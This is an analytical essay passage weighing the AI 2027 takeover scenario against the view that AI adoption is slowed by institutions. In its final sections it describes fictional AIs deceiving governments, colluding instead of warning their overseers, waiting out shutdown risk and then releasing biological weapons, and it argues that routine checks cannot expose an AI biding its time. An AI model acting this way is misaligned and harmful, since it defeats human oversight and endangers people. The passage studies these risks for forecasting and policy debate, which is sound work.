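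Defenders have responded with more repairs. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Experts told the newspaper that rushed repairs can fail because they change core parts of a system, and blamed the surge for some of that month's outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that the US government saw no sign of an attack or of a link between the outages. The defenders' feedback loop has become much shorter, but they seem to make more mistakes as a result. An AI planning a takeover could not count on opponents taking months to react, though it might benefit from the confusion when they react in haste.

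### Do institutions set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that stories like *AI 2027* leave out the slowest part of the feedback loop, which is people and organisations adopting new technology. In *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In many safety-critical fields, the AI in use is decades behind AI research. Organisations there still rely mostly on simple statistical models, because nobody can anticipate every situation in which a complicated one might fail. For example, a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

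Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further in accepting that AI will transform society, and they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they still think human and organisational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. They criticise the belief that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles, which they find among both AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. They also doubt that AI research is as close to full automation as tests on checkable tasks suggest, because in open-ended trials they ran themselves, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

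If they are right, the factory stage of *AI 2027* happens far too quickly, and so does the generals' handover of control over weapons. The scenario attributes this speed to an arms race, in which governments waive their own rules because they fear that a rival will do so first. Binder similarly argues that competition makes restraint unstable. The hospital evidence does not settle this, since a hospital that waits ten years to adopt a tool has no reason to fear an attack from a rival.

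*AI is not normal technology* instead argues that whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035 is the wrong question, though it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on that question. It gives biological weapons as the most concrete route to catastrophe. Someone could use AI to make one without waiting for hospitals, courts or ministries to adopt the technology.

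Slow institutions therefore hinder an AI that needs them to act, for example by approving a factory, but help an AI that they might otherwise stop. *AI 2027* is very favourable to its AI in both respects, because governments grant permissions within months and the people who suspect Agent-4 never manage to stop it. In June 2026, by contrast, the US government restricted a model first, although officials might behave differently towards an AI that had advised them every day for months.

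Kokotajlo's record is another reason to doubt these stages. His 2021 essay about the following five years foresaw several developments, including models that reason in writing and export controls on AI chips. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, calls its technical predictions eerily accurate but says that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. The part of *AI 2027* that follows the automation of research consists largely of predictions about society. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should prepare to react nimbly to effects that nobody can foresee. This advice is much the same as the argument from speed, except that people make the corrections.

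In November 2025, the two groups published a joint essay on how far they agree, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*.

### The step that allows one attempt

In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone but actually serves the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours. It cannot secretly rehearse this attack on any realistic scale, and if the attack failed, all the survivors would turn against it.

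Consensus-1 makes up for the lack of corrections by waiting until it needs hardly any. By 2030 it has armies of drones, most of the world's factories and the trust of nearly every government, so even a crude forecast of how people would resist is good enough. This illustrates Gwern's principle that force can substitute for prediction. The earlier stages, with their many small corrections, build up the force that the last stage requires. An AI that had to strike sooner to avoid being shut down would need much better foresight. Agent-5 considers a coup in December 2027 but rejects it because people could probably still "pull the plug".

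One opponent in the scenario, the Chinese AI DeepCent-2, is fast enough to interfere with Agent-5. In early 2028 it realises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. It could warn its government, but it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead. The deal might hold because the two sides replace their machines gradually and check each other as they go, so neither has to trust the other for years at a time. This is plausible, but it is one of the scenario's most important assumptions, because if DeepCent-2 had exposed Agent-5, people would have had an ally that could keep up with it.

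In the scenario, people probably lose their last plausible chance to keep control at the end of December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. They keep checking, and they see new medicines, rising incomes and no sign of treachery, so their trust grows with every quiet week. But an AI waiting for a better moment would behave the same during those weeks as a safe one, so checking more often would not have helped them.
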